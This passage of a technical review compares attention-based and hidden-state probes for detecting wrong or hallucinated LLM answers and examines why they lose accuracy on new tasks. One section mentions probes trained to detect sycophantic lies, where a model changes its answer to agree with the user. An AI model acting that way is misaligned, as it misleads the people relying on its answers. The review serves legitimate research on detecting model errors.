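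The comparison with hidden states in that paper is also indirect. With Llama-3.2-3B, attention divergence scored 0.835 on TriviaQA and 0.906 on TruthfulQA, against 0.850 and 0.823 for a hidden-state probe. The probe's figures come from *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, so the two detectors may not have been tested on the same answers, labels or splits. Van Dijk turned TruthfulQA into a multiple-choice test with one-letter answers and used only 272 questions per run. On TriviaQA, the gap of 0.015 is smaller than the range in van Dijk's own results, which run from 0.835 to 0.871 for the same model and dataset in different parts of the paper.

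In one analysis that bears on transfer, van Dijk recorded which heads the L1 classifier selected on each of four datasets. It selected no head on all four. It selected a few on several, such as a layer 31 head in Mistral-7B that was useful on GSM8K, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Many others were strong predictors on one dataset but were not selected on the rest.

This is only weak evidence that a classifier trained on one dataset would fail on another. Many heads carry overlapping information, so a small change in the data can change which of them an L1 penalty keeps. Two classifiers could therefore share no heads and still transfer well to each other's data.

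More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, studied mathematical reasoning. At each step of the model's answer, they average the Shannon entropy of the attention heads in each layer, then take the standard deviation of these averages across layers. Three layers with average entropies of 1, 2 and 3 have a dispersion of 0.82, while three layers that all average 2 have a dispersion of 0. They call this "temporal" dispersion, although the formula compares layers within a single step.

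The paper describes the measure as unsupervised, but its results come from a logistic regression trained on labelled answers. That regression combines dispersion, the mean and maximum attention entropy, and a measure of attention confidence. The baseline is another logistic regression that uses the entropy and probability of the model's output.

| Test | Output features | Attention features | Gain |
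|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.049 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.076 |

More and Pawar don't test a hidden-state probe or transfer to new tasks. Their largest gain comes from only 254 answers. They report very small p-values, but they appear to have calculated them by treating 50 overlapping cross-validation results as separate measurements, which would exaggerate the certainty. The gains may not come from the dispersion measure, since they identify mean and maximum entropy as the features with significant weight in the classifier.

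Those two features had opposite signs, and a high maximum entropy predicted a wrong answer. Van Dijk found what looks like the reverse on TriviaQA, where wrong answers were more likely to contain moments of extremely concentrated attention. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the studies used different models, tasks and summaries of attention, and the sign of a regression weight can depend on the other inputs. But if errors come with wide attention in algebra and narrow attention in trivia, a classifier trained on one could rank wrong answers above right ones on the other. Training on TriviaQA and testing on MATH-500 with the same language model would test this directly.

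## Why do hidden-state probes lose accuracy on new tasks, and when do they keep it?

A linear probe scores an answer by how far its hidden state lies along one direction. If right and wrong answers in a new task differ along another direction, the probe will separate them poorly, even if it did well on its original task. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that the direction that separates right from wrong answers usually changes from task to task.

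### Seven tasks and their directions

Azizian and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes to predict answer correctness on seven datasets. Four cover general knowledge (Natural Questions, SimpleQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD), one covers biology (BioASQ), and two cover maths (SVAMP and the harder GSM8K). They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini, and their main results use the last token at Qwen's last layer.

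Probes transferred fairly well among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all test factual recall. Biology and maths stayed largely isolated from the other tasks. Azizian and colleagues offer four pieces of evidence about the cause:

- *Angles between probes.* They compared the probes' weight vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Most pairs were below 0.5, but TriviaQA and Natural Questions were above 0.7.
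- *Coordinates used.* An L1 penalty left each probe with only some of the 3,584 coordinates, without lowering its AUROC. Most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of their coordinates, while TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30%.
- *Loss and angle.* The better aligned two probes were, the less accuracy they lost on each other's task, with a correlation of 0.59.
- *Clusters.* On a two-dimensional map that places similar hidden states close together, answers grouped mainly by task. The difference between right and wrong answers was secondary.

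A probe can fall to chance on a new task if the direction that separates wrong answers from right ones is perpendicular to the one it learned. In a simple example, hidden states have two coordinates, x and y, each with a standard deviation of 1. Wrong trivia answers average 2 higher on x than right ones, and wrong maths answers average 2 higher on y. A probe trained on trivia uses only x, so its AUROC is 0.92 on trivia but 0.5 on maths. A probe trained on maths would reach 0.92 on maths.

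Most measured angles are less extreme than this. Azizian and colleagues describe cosines below 0.5 as near-orthogonal, but in the example the trivia probe would still score 0.76 on maths at a cosine of 0.5. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions would nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so a value of 0.3 or 0.4 suggests the probes have something in common.

The sparse probes are weaker evidence than the angles, since an L1 penalty can select coordinates as arbitrarily as it selects attention heads, and two small sets of coordinates would overlap little by chance alone. The correlation of 0.59 means that the angle accounts for about 35% of the variation in lost accuracy, and all 42 train-test pairs come from just seven probes. This is limited support for the claim by Azizian and colleagues that misalignment causes the loss.

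### When the angle misleads

Part of the unexplained variation may come from measuring probe similarity by cosine, which ignores how much each hidden-state coordinate varies. Suppose two probes use coordinates x and y, one with weights (1, 3) and the other with weights (1, −3). If y barely changes from answer to answer, both probes rank answers almost entirely by x. Their rankings nearly match, even though the cosine between their weights is −0.8.

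Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this by weighting the cosine by how much the new task's hidden states vary in each direction:

weighted cosine = (u · Σv) / √((u · Σu)(v · Σv)),

where u and v are the two probes' weight vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of the new data. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. If y has a standard deviation of 0.01 and x of 1, the two probes above have a weighted cosine of 0.998.

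They tested probes for true statements and for several kinds of lying on Llama-3.3-70B. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the test to 24 datasets and two more models. The weighted version explained at least 93% in every condition, while the plain version fell as low as 6%. They also explain why the fit is so close. If scores follow a bell curve within each group,

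AUROC = Φ(s / √2),

where s is the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the typical spread within a group, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Setting s to 2 and 1 gives the 0.92 and 0.76 in the earlier example. The weighted cosine depends on s in a similar S-shaped way, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

The weighted cosine can identify a transfer failure but can't predict one, because computing it requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the new task. It is also low wherever transfer fails, so it doesn't make the original probes any more useful there. But it does weaken the case for inferring separate error signals from a low plain cosine. Ying and colleagues found five mutually perpendicular directions that each separated truth from falsehood well across all their domains, so two probes can be perpendicular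 and still work on the same task.

### The same statement with a different prompt

The direction a probe learns can change with the prompt, even when the facts stay the same. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France." In one version the statement stood alone, and in another it followed the question "Is the following correct?" For simple factual statements, the directions learned from the two versions were almost perpendicular in some layers. Directions learned from different wordings of the instruction were closely aligned, so the direction seems to depend mainly on whether the prompt asks for a judgement at all.

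Moving a probe from bare statements to the version with the question sharply reduced its AUROC at some layers for simple facts. But asking the model for a judgement also improved some transfer. A probe trained on two-step sums, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48, transferred only weakly to factual statements without an instruction, but averaged an AUROC of 0.96 with any of the three instructions tested. Arithmetic and factual recall can therefore share a direction, at least when the model is given the same task in both.

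Probes can also lose accuracy when the task gets harder. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements that count cities in a list of two, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." It scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, although the wording and required knowledge barely changed. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model can check a two-city list by recalling two facts, but must keep count for a longer one. The statements also got longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

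Whether a probe transfers can also depend on the layer it reads. A probe trained on sentences like the one about Paris was nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, however, it scored close to 0, far worse than guessing, on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". By the middle layers it classified both kinds well. In-distribution scores did not reveal the failure in the earlier layers. All these tests use statements written in advance, not the model's own answers.

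### Transfer that works in only one direction

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B, one for TriviaQA and one for MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The MNLI probe scored 0.934 on TriviaQA, close to the TriviaQA probe's 0.986. But the TriviaQA probe scored only 0.587 on MNLI, compared with 0.868 for the MNLI probe.

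The cosine between the two probes can't explain why transfer works in only one direction, since it is the same both ways (0.13 here). One-way transfer can arise if the tasks share only some of their error signal. Suppose trivia errors raise feature x by 2 and feature y by 6, while MNLI errors raise only x, also by 2. The MNLI probe uses x and scores 0.92 on both tasks. The trivia probe gives y three times as much weight as x, so it is almost perfect on trivia but scores only 0.67 on MNLI, where y is noise. Kumaran and colleagues similarly propose that the MNLI probe picks up a general signal, while the TriviaQA probe relies on something more specific.

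These probes predicted whether the model would answer yes when asked to check its own answer, not whether the answer was correct. The model answered yes for 68% of its wrong trivia answers, so even a perfect predictor of that verdict would miss about two-thirds of the errors. When Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict which wrong answers the model would correct when it changed them, transfer was close to chance in both directions (0.547 and 0.477).

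In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) looked for a hidden-state direction for correctness itself. They averaged the difference between the hidden states of correct and incorrect options on 50 questions from ARC, a multiple-choice science test, and used the resulting direction to choose answers on other tests. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the option to which the model assigns the highest probability.

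| Test | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| Chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| World history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a passage sensibly) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

The ARC direction raised accuracy on most factual subjects, even history, but lowered it on HellaSwag. Transfer explains only part of the HellaSwag losses, because even a direction fitted to HellaSwag changed accuracy by +6.4, −4.7 and −16.4 points. Accuracy was another 10 to 17 points lower with the ARC direction. On TruthfulQA, the ARC direction raised accuracy slightly, while TruthfulQA's own direction raised it by 38 to 45 points.

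The biology result also shows that a direction can transfer between tasks despite a low cosine. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ARC and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16, yet the ARC direction added 20 points on biology while the biology direction added nothing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that their small biology sample gave a noisy direction. Noise also lowers the cosine between two estimated directions, which can make related tasks look unrelated.

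### Probes that keep their accuracy

The best evidence for transfer comes from Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*. They used the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, to predict whether its answer would be right. Their probe uses a direction computed on TriviaQA, the average hidden state for correctly answered questions minus the average for the others. They did this for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

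| Test questions | AUROC across six models |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA (held out) | 0.73–0.83 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 |
| A notable person's birth year | 0.68–0.83 |
| Which country won an Olympic event | 0.59–0.77 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 |

For five of the six models, the direction scored higher on cities than on TriviaQA itself. To check whether it only recognised certain kinds of question, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a second classifier on a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate model. This classifier did better than the direction on TriviaQA for five of the six models (0.76 to 0.85 overall), but its score fell to between 0.66 and 0.71 on cities and to 0.53 or less on arithmetic. The hidden states therefore contain something that transfers better than the topic or wording of the question. The researchers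 suggest that it is close to confidence, since questions to which a model replied "I don't know" had especially low values along the direction.

Most of these test sets resemble TriviaQA, because each asks for one fact from memory, with a short answer and no supporting text. Simple arithmetic differs more in content, but a question like "What is 5 plus 2?" has the same form. The failure on GSM8K therefore doesn't extend to all mathematics. It may be due to the number of steps, since a signal taken only from the question can't detect a mistake made partway through the solution.

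Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) report even higher scores in *DRIFT*, using a small neural network on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B. (Their DRIFT is unrelated to Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe of the same name.) They trained the network on each of four datasets in turn and tested it on the others. Most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 using only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 using the answer as well. All four datasets test knowledge without supporting text. Three of them (TriviaQA, NQ-Open and WebQuestions) contain short factual questions, while MMLU-Pro is less similar, with multiple-choice questions from 14 academic and professional subjects. This is good evidence for transfer between knowledge tests, but the datasets include no summaries, long answers or questions about a supplied passage.

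CLAP is a probe that takes the last token's hidden states from every layer and learns how to combine them. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, tested it on 20 train-test pairs drawn from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and three sets of simple facts about cities, athletes and films. On average it beat a last-layer probe by 1% to 6%, depending on the model. Compared with a probe on the layer that did best in training, it ranged from 1.6% worse to 3.6% better.

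Despite these relative gains, the absolute scores are low. With the original Llama-7B, CLAP scored 0.82 on TriviaQA, but only 0.57 when trained on TriviaQA and tested on cities, and 0.56 when trained on Natural Questions and tested on cities. A simpler classifier that used all the layers at once also scored about 0.57 when transferred from TriviaQA to cities. CLAP may therefore be slightly better at this transfer than competing methods, but none of them does it well.

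Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested nearly the same transfer, from trivia to the countries of cities, and scored at least 0.73 on all six models. They used newer models, read hidden states from the question instead of the end of the answer, and took a difference of averages instead of training a classifier with about a million parameters. Any of these differences could explain the gap in scores. Running both methods on the same model and answers would show which one does.

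The evidence for transfer is less clear when the model is given a text to work from. *Grounding Probes* reports AUROCs of 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval's question-answering set, but weaker transfer to HaluEval's dialogue and summarisation sets. Even the high scores may not carry over to errors that arise naturally, because HaluEval's errors are ready-made. Those scores also contrast with the near-chance scores of RAGTruth detectors on SQuAD. *Grounding Probes* also reports that the default threshold for flagging an answer became less suitable under transfer.

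### Training on uncertainty instead of correctness

Some researchers train probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question several times. If eight of ten answers are Paris and two are Lyon, the entropy is −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2 = 0.50. If all ten are Paris, it is 0. A semantic entropy probe learns to predict this entropy from a single pass through the model. Training it requires no reference answers, because the entropy is computed from the model's own answers.

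Training probes to predict the model's own uncertainty could help them transfer, because the labels don't depend on how each dataset defines a correct answer. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and the labels would not mark that answer as uncertain. Azizian and colleagues report that Kossen and colleagues found such probes less sensitive to the choice of layer on new tasks.

The comparison by Suresh and colleagues is much less favourable to semantic entropy probes. Averaged over their 20 pairs, CLAP beat these probes by 15% to 45%, depending on the model. If the 45% for Llama-7B is a relative gain, the probes scored below 0.5 unless CLAP averaged more than 0.73. CLAP scored only 0.56 and 0.57 on cities, so the probes may well have done worse than guessing. Such a low score could also mean that the probes were poorly suited to this set-up, so the value of training on semantic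 entropy remains unsettled.

### Training on several tasks at once

Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six of their datasets to test whether more tasks would give it a broader direction than one task does. On the seventh dataset, it still did substantially worse than a probe trained on that dataset. They also used labels from the seventh dataset to find the best weighted sum of the other six probes' directions, and this also did worse than the probe trained on the seventh. A more complex classifier, which sent each answer to some of 16 small neural networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets. It remained worse than the probe trained on the seventh even when they used the seventh dataset to choose its settings.

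Probes did much better when the training tasks included the target. A probe trained on all seven datasets did almost as well on each as that dataset's own probe, and so did the sum of the seven separate probes. Azizian and colleagues see this as further evidence of orthogonality, arguing that overlapping directions would interfere when added. But the result doesn't rule out overlap, because directions that point the same way reinforce each other and only opposing ones cancel.

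Ying and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar result. Their probes for factual truth scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. But a probe trained on all their datasets together did well on each one. They conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one dataset fails to find it.

The experiment doesn't establish that conclusion. In the earlier example, trivia errors shift only x and maths errors shift only y, yet the score x + y reaches 0.84 on both tasks. This score adds two unrelated signals, so it would be useless on a third task whose errors shift some other coordinate. Ying and colleagues say their general directions may likewise combine domain-specific ones. To show that a direction is general, researchers have to test it on a task left out of training, and Azizian and colleagues' probes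 did poorly in that test.

Six tasks may be too few to find the direction they share. Suppose each task's direction consists of a shared part of length 1 and a specific part of length 3, with all the specific parts perpendicular to one another and to the shared part. A single probe has a cosine of 0.32 with the shared part. Averaging six probes raises this to 0.63, and averaging 40 raises it to 0.90, because averaging shrinks the specific parts but not the shared part. Real tasks won't be this regular, but the pattern fits a result by Liu and colleagues (2024) that Ying and colleagues describe. Probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data, while those trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred robustly.

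Without broader training, letting fewer wrong answers pass as correct also means rejecting many more right ones. Azizian and colleagues aimed to set thresholds on their six-dataset probes that would let through no more than 30% of wrong answers on the seventh task. The default threshold let through 34% on average, and 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. The most conservative method they tried let through only 9%, but it accepted 24% of the right answers, compared with 52% for the default.

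### Is the problem in the hidden states or the classifier?

The usual way to separate these explanations is to train a second probe on the new task. If it succeeds where the transferred probe failed, the hidden states contain a usable signal and the first probe had the wrong direction. The results for the five-city lists and MNLI fit this pattern: the transferred probes scored 0.57 and 0.587, and the new ones 0.82 and 0.868. GSM8K fits too, since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report decent in-distribution performance on all their datasets. In other cases the signal is weak. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sums with three operations, and it scored only 0.59 on the same task with one of the instructions, so a better choice of training data would probably not have helped much.

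This test can overstate how much error signal the new task contains, because the second probe may only have learned which kinds of problem tend to be hard. Such cues can predict errors well, since the classifier that saw only the question's text scored up to 0.85 on TriviaQA. Part of the accuracy that a probe appears to lose in transfer may therefore have come from these cues rather than from a sign of error.

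A probe's training data appears to matter more than its form, and a more powerful classifier doesn't seem to prevent the loss of accuracy. Azizian and colleagues' neural networks failed on distant tasks, while a neural network in Bhatnagar and colleagues' tests and a simple difference of averages in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' tests both worked on nearby ones. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from the fitted direction, although the effect of prompts shows that the hidden states also change with what the model is asked to do.

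A more decisive experiment would keep one distant task, such as GSM8K, out of training and add other tasks one at a time. If the probe's score on GSM8K rose steadily towards the score of a probe trained on GSM8K, that would mean the tasks share a signal that training on fewer tasks had missed. If it levelled off near chance after dozens of varied tasks, Azizian and colleagues' view that each kind of task has its own direction would be much harder to dispute.

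## Why might attention features survive a change of task better?

The direction in the hidden states that separates right from wrong answers often changes with the task. Attention features contain no information that the hidden states lack, so if they transfer better, it must be because of what they leave out or how a classifier uses what remains. There are four main possible reasons: attention features may contain less information about the topic, there may be fewer of them to overfit, their relation to error may have the same sign on every task, or widely spread attention may be a sign of things the model never properly learned.

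More than one of these explanations could be true. The advantage itself is also uncertain. It averaged 0.03 to 0.05 in the broadest comparison on supplied texts, and the figures for answer correctness conflict.

### Less information about the topic

A hidden-state probe can learn to detect a topic that correlates with errors only in its training set. Head entropy makes this harder because it doesn't record which words received the attention. A head that puts 0.7 of its weight on "aspirin" and 0.3 on "dose" has the same entropy as one that puts 0.7 on "Casablanca" and 0.3 on "director".

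Hidden states offer a classifier this kind of information, since they cluster by task. They also reflect wording. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* measures, at each layer, the distance between the average hidden states of truthful and hallucinated answers, divided by the spread within each group. For several combinations of model and dataset, this ratio peaked in the first layers, where the two groups still overlapped heavily. The paper attributes these early peaks to token identity rather than truthfulness. A probe could therefore learn wording, but this result doesn't show that the middle-layer probes used in most studies do so.

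The main objection is that attention can reveal the task even though it contains no words. Many heads have specialised roles. A head that responds to names will attend sharply when the text contains one and behave differently when it doesn't, so the pattern across a thousand heads may reveal a lot about the text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigns roles to heads based on the inputs being studied instead of reusing roles from earlier work, because a head's role depends on the inputs. Some roles are more stable than others. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) compares the most important 3% of heads across seven datasets and finds that heads for recognising the set of possible labels recur more often than heads for matching a label to the question.

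The clearest evidence of leakage comes from models that process speech. Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, trained logistic regressions on four attention features per head:

- *AudioRatio* compares a head's attention to the audio with its attention to the text written so far.
- *AudioConsistency* is the correlation between its attention to the audio at one step and at the next.
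- *AudioEntropy* is the spread of its attention within the audio.
- *TextEntropy* is the spread of its attention within the text input.

Detectors trained on transcription scored barely above guessing when tested on translation, with a PR-AUC of 0.15 for Qwen-2-Audio and 0.08 for Voxtral-3B, where guessing gives 0.05. Detectors trained on translation reached 0.44 with both models. The transferred detectors also flagged 90% and 84% of the translations, although only the worst 5% counted as hallucinations. The attention features had evidently shifted so much between the two tasks that most translations resembled bad transcriptions.

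The recordings and the labels changed along with the task. The transcription labels came from word errors and a semantic score, while the translation labels came from a translation-quality score. New recordings alone can cause a large shift. On a set of telephone calls, the transcription detector for Qwen-2-Audio flagged 79% of the outputs, although only 21% were hallucinated. Whatever caused the shift, these attention features contained much more than information about whether the output was wrong.

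Waldendorf and colleagues also compared the 50 most useful heads for each task. Two random sets of 50 would share about 5%.

| Feature | Shared heads, Qwen-2-Audio | Shared heads, Voxtral-3B |
|---|---|---|
| AudioConsistency | 32% | 26% |
| AudioRatio | 22% | 18% |
| TextEntropy | 14% | 14% |
| AudioEntropy | 10% | 8% |

The entropy features overlapped least, which gives some reason to doubt that entropy is the most portable attention feature. But Waldendorf and colleagues acknowledge that the low overlap may only reflect redundancy among the heads.

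Attention classifiers can also fail when the topic stays the same. Ostmeier and colleagues trained head-entropy classifiers on answers the model wrote with almost no randomness, then tested them on answers to questions from the same datasets written with normal random sampling. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the classifiers did about as well as before. On MedMCQA, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.94 to 0.70 for Qwen3-8B. The models' accuracy on MedMCQA also dropped to 18% and 12%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of the answers had probably stopped following the required format.

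### Fewer inputs to overfit

A classifier with more inputs has more chances to find patterns that exist only in its training data. Hidden states provide more inputs than attention features do, but the difference is modest when there is one feature per head. In the models that Ostmeier and colleagues studied, a hidden state has between 1.3 and 5 times as many coordinates as the model has heads. The ratio is lowest for Qwen3-32B, which has 4,096 heads and a hidden state with 5,120 coordinates.

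If the hidden-state probe did worse on new tasks because it had memorised individual training examples, it would also do worse on new examples from the training dataset. But in the later version of the head-entropy work, the probe and head entropy performed equally well on those examples. The gap on new tasks would therefore have to come from patterns that hold in one dataset but not another. A larger input may contain more of these patterns, so the argument about size is hard to separate from the argument about topic.

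Two other results from the same work suggest that the number of inputs is not the main cause. Lookback ratios and head entropies both supply one input per head, but when Ostmeier and colleagues moved them to new datasets, the lookback classifier fell more, from 0.82 to 0.65, while the entropy classifier fell from 0.87 to 0.74. The ICR score supplies far fewer inputs, only one per layer in its original design, and it transferred worst of the three, falling from 0.77 to 0.49.

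Size does matter among attention features, at least in one model. The table gives PR-AUCs for Waldendorf and colleagues' Voxtral-3B transcription detectors on parliamentary speeches, on which they were trained, and on the telephone calls. The calls contain more hallucinations, which affects PR-AUC, so the scores are best compared within each column.

| Number of features | Speeches (familiar) | Telephone calls (new) |
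|---|---|---|
| 3,840 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 300 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 99 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Cutting the features to 99 lowered the score by 0.03 on familiar recordings and raised it by 0.09 on new ones. The 99 were those that an L1 penalty selected in at least four of five training runs, so the gain may come as much from choosing stable features as from having fewer. For Qwen-2-Audio, cutting from 4,096 features to 300 did not improve the score on the calls (0.61 and 0.59). Even with only 300 features, both models' detectors failed when the task changed to translation.

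#### Hidden states cut down to size

A direct test is to compress the hidden states until both detectors have inputs of the same length. The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA), which doesn't use the labels. It replaces the original coordinates with fewer combinations of them that preserve as much of the variation as possible.

Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026), in *EnsemHalDet*, made such a comparison with models that answer questions about images. They trained one logistic regression on the output vector of each attention head and one on the hidden state of each layer, then compared the best regression of each kind. They also compressed the hidden states to the length of a single head's output, which for Llama is 128 numbers instead of 4,096. The table gives the AUROC on CRAG-MM, a set of questions about images.

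| Model | Best attention head | Best layer, full hidden state | Best layer, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.787 | 0.755 | 0.857 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.863 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.744 | 0.721 | 0.818 |

The full-size hidden states predicted errors less well than the attention heads on all three models, but better on all three when compressed to the same size. On a second dataset, the compressed hidden states did better on two models and worse by 0.012 on the third. The full-size result was likely to be poor because a probe on 4,096 coordinates has more weights than there were training examples (about 3,100).

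This is a reason to be cautious about studies that compare attention features with an uncompressed probe on a small dataset. It is weaker evidence about transfer, because Miyazato and colleagues trained and tested on the same datasets. Also, a head's output vector contains the content that the head moved, which lookback ratios and entropies leave out, so it isn't an attention feature.

Tuning a probe's L2 penalty may make compression unnecessary. *Grounding Probes* reports tests on RAGTruth with four models and about 15,000 training answers. With default settings, probes on the full hidden state reached an AUROC of up to 0.9995 on their training data but only 0.786 to 0.851 on test data. Cutting the hidden states to 512 components raised the test scores to between 0.879 and 0.894. Keeping every coordinate and tuning the L2 penalty on the training data gave slightly higher scores, between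 0.886 and 0.900. The probes needed some limit on how closely they could fit the training data, and reducing the number of inputs was only one way to impose it. A hidden-state probe with an untuned penalty is therefore a weak baseline for an attention feature.

Within one dataset, a hidden-state probe may need very few inputs. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), each probe's peak accuracy varied by at most 5 percentage points as the number of components ranged from 4 to 64. Even the smallest models in the head-entropy studies have hundreds of heads.

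But small probes still lose accuracy on new tasks. The 512-component probes in *Grounding Probes* scored 0.643 to 0.704 on HaluEval's summaries, 0.10 to 0.17 lower than on RAGTruth's summaries. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reduces the hidden states to just two numbers, chosen to track an automatic score of each answer's quality. These numbers partly separated right answers from wrong ones on familiar data, but most of the separation disappeared when they were chosen using a different task. Probes trained separately on each dataset still did well, so the information was present but its relation to correctness had changed. This shows that even a very simple summary of the hidden states can be specific to a task, though it isn't quite a test of a two-input classifier, because choosing the two numbers involved the labels and every coordinate of the hidden states.

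Smaller inputs might help more with a change of model. *HalluWord* (2026) tests a probe that detects image-description errors in one model, using a learned mapping to apply it to five others. Increasing the input from 128 to 512 components raised the F1 score on the original model from 68.0 to 68.3 but lowered the average on the others from 49.4 to 47.0. The drop is small, and one of the five models accounts for much of it.

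### A sign chosen in advance

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples whether high entropy in a given attention head predicts a right or a wrong answer. If that relation reverses on a new task, the head's entropy moves the score in the wrong direction. A formula that always assigns higher risk to wider attention can't learn the wrong sign from an unrepresentative dataset.

Ostmeier and colleagues' untrained average over all heads did as well on new datasets as their trained classifier. Some of the classifier's learned weights must have helped on those datasets while others hurt, and reversed signs are an obvious possible reason for the harm.

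If a fixed sign were enough, other untrained averages should also survive a change of task. Ostmeier and colleagues tried several, and the table shows the AUROC of each, averaged over five datasets.

| Untrained average | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head entropy | 0.536 | 0.733 | 0.815 | 0.821 | 0.800 |
| Attention to self (LLM-Check) | 0.501 | 0.740 | 0.769 | 0.743 | 0.691 |
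| Lookback ratio | 0.516 | 0.499 | 0.656 | 0.652 | 0.611 |
| Hidden state | 0.517 | 0.730 | 0.346 | 0.750 | 0.671 |
| ICR score | 0.522 | 0.773 | 0.271 | 0.421 | 0.465 |

The lookback ratio also has a fixed sign, but it does poorly. It scored 0.376 on MATH, so its sign was wrong there. A fixed formula therefore doesn't guarantee a fixed relation to error, and something about entropy in particular must make its relation to error steadier.

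The hidden-state average does better than one might expect. It nearly matches head entropy on Gemma and comes within 0.07 to 0.13 of it on the two larger Qwen models, but it predicts in the wrong direction on Qwen3-1.7B. That would matter less if only the task changed and the model stayed the same, because a few labelled answers would show that the score's sign needs reversing for that model. The reversed score would average 0.654. The comparison also puts hidden states at a disadvantage, because the average of a vector's coordinates depends on the residual stream's arbitrary coordinate system. A fairer fixed score would use a quantity that doesn't change under rotation, such as the vector's length.

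Giving every head the same sign also has a drawback, which probably explains head entropy's poor score on Llama-3.1-8B. If errors raise one head's entropy by 0.1 and lower another's by 0.1, their average doesn't change.

### Attention that training has not settled

Ostmeier and colleagues explain head entropy by how models learn. During training, each error in the model's predictions produces a gradient, which is used to adjust the numbers in the model to reduce that error. They argue that these adjustments affect diffuse attention more than sharp attention, so patterns that training has reinforced should end up sharp. If a head is still diffuse when the model answers a question, the model may never have learned the relevant association well. This sign would not depend on the question's subject, which would explain why it transfers to new tasks.

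The argument starts with softmax, which turns a head's raw scores s into attention weights p. A small change in one score affects all the weights:

- Raising s_i changes its own weight at the rate p_i(1 − p_i).
- Raising s_j changes a different weight p_i at the rate −p_i p_j, because the weights must still sum to 1.

The table of all these rates is the Jacobian matrix, J = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is

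Σ p_i(1 − p_i) = 1 − Σp² = 1 − exp(−H2).

The last step follows from the definition H2 = −log Σp², so a head with higher entropy always has a larger trace. The trace is 0.06 for a head with weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and 0.75 for a head with four weights of 0.25.

The trace adds up how strongly each weight responds to its own score. It doesn't measure how far one training step can move the head. A more common measure of a matrix's overall size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, also called the Schatten-2 norm. Entropy and this norm don't rise together, although Ostmeier and colleagues said they did in the February version.

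| Attention | H2 | Trace | Schatten-2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 on one token, 0.01 on three others | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Even over 2 tokens | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Even over 4 tokens | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
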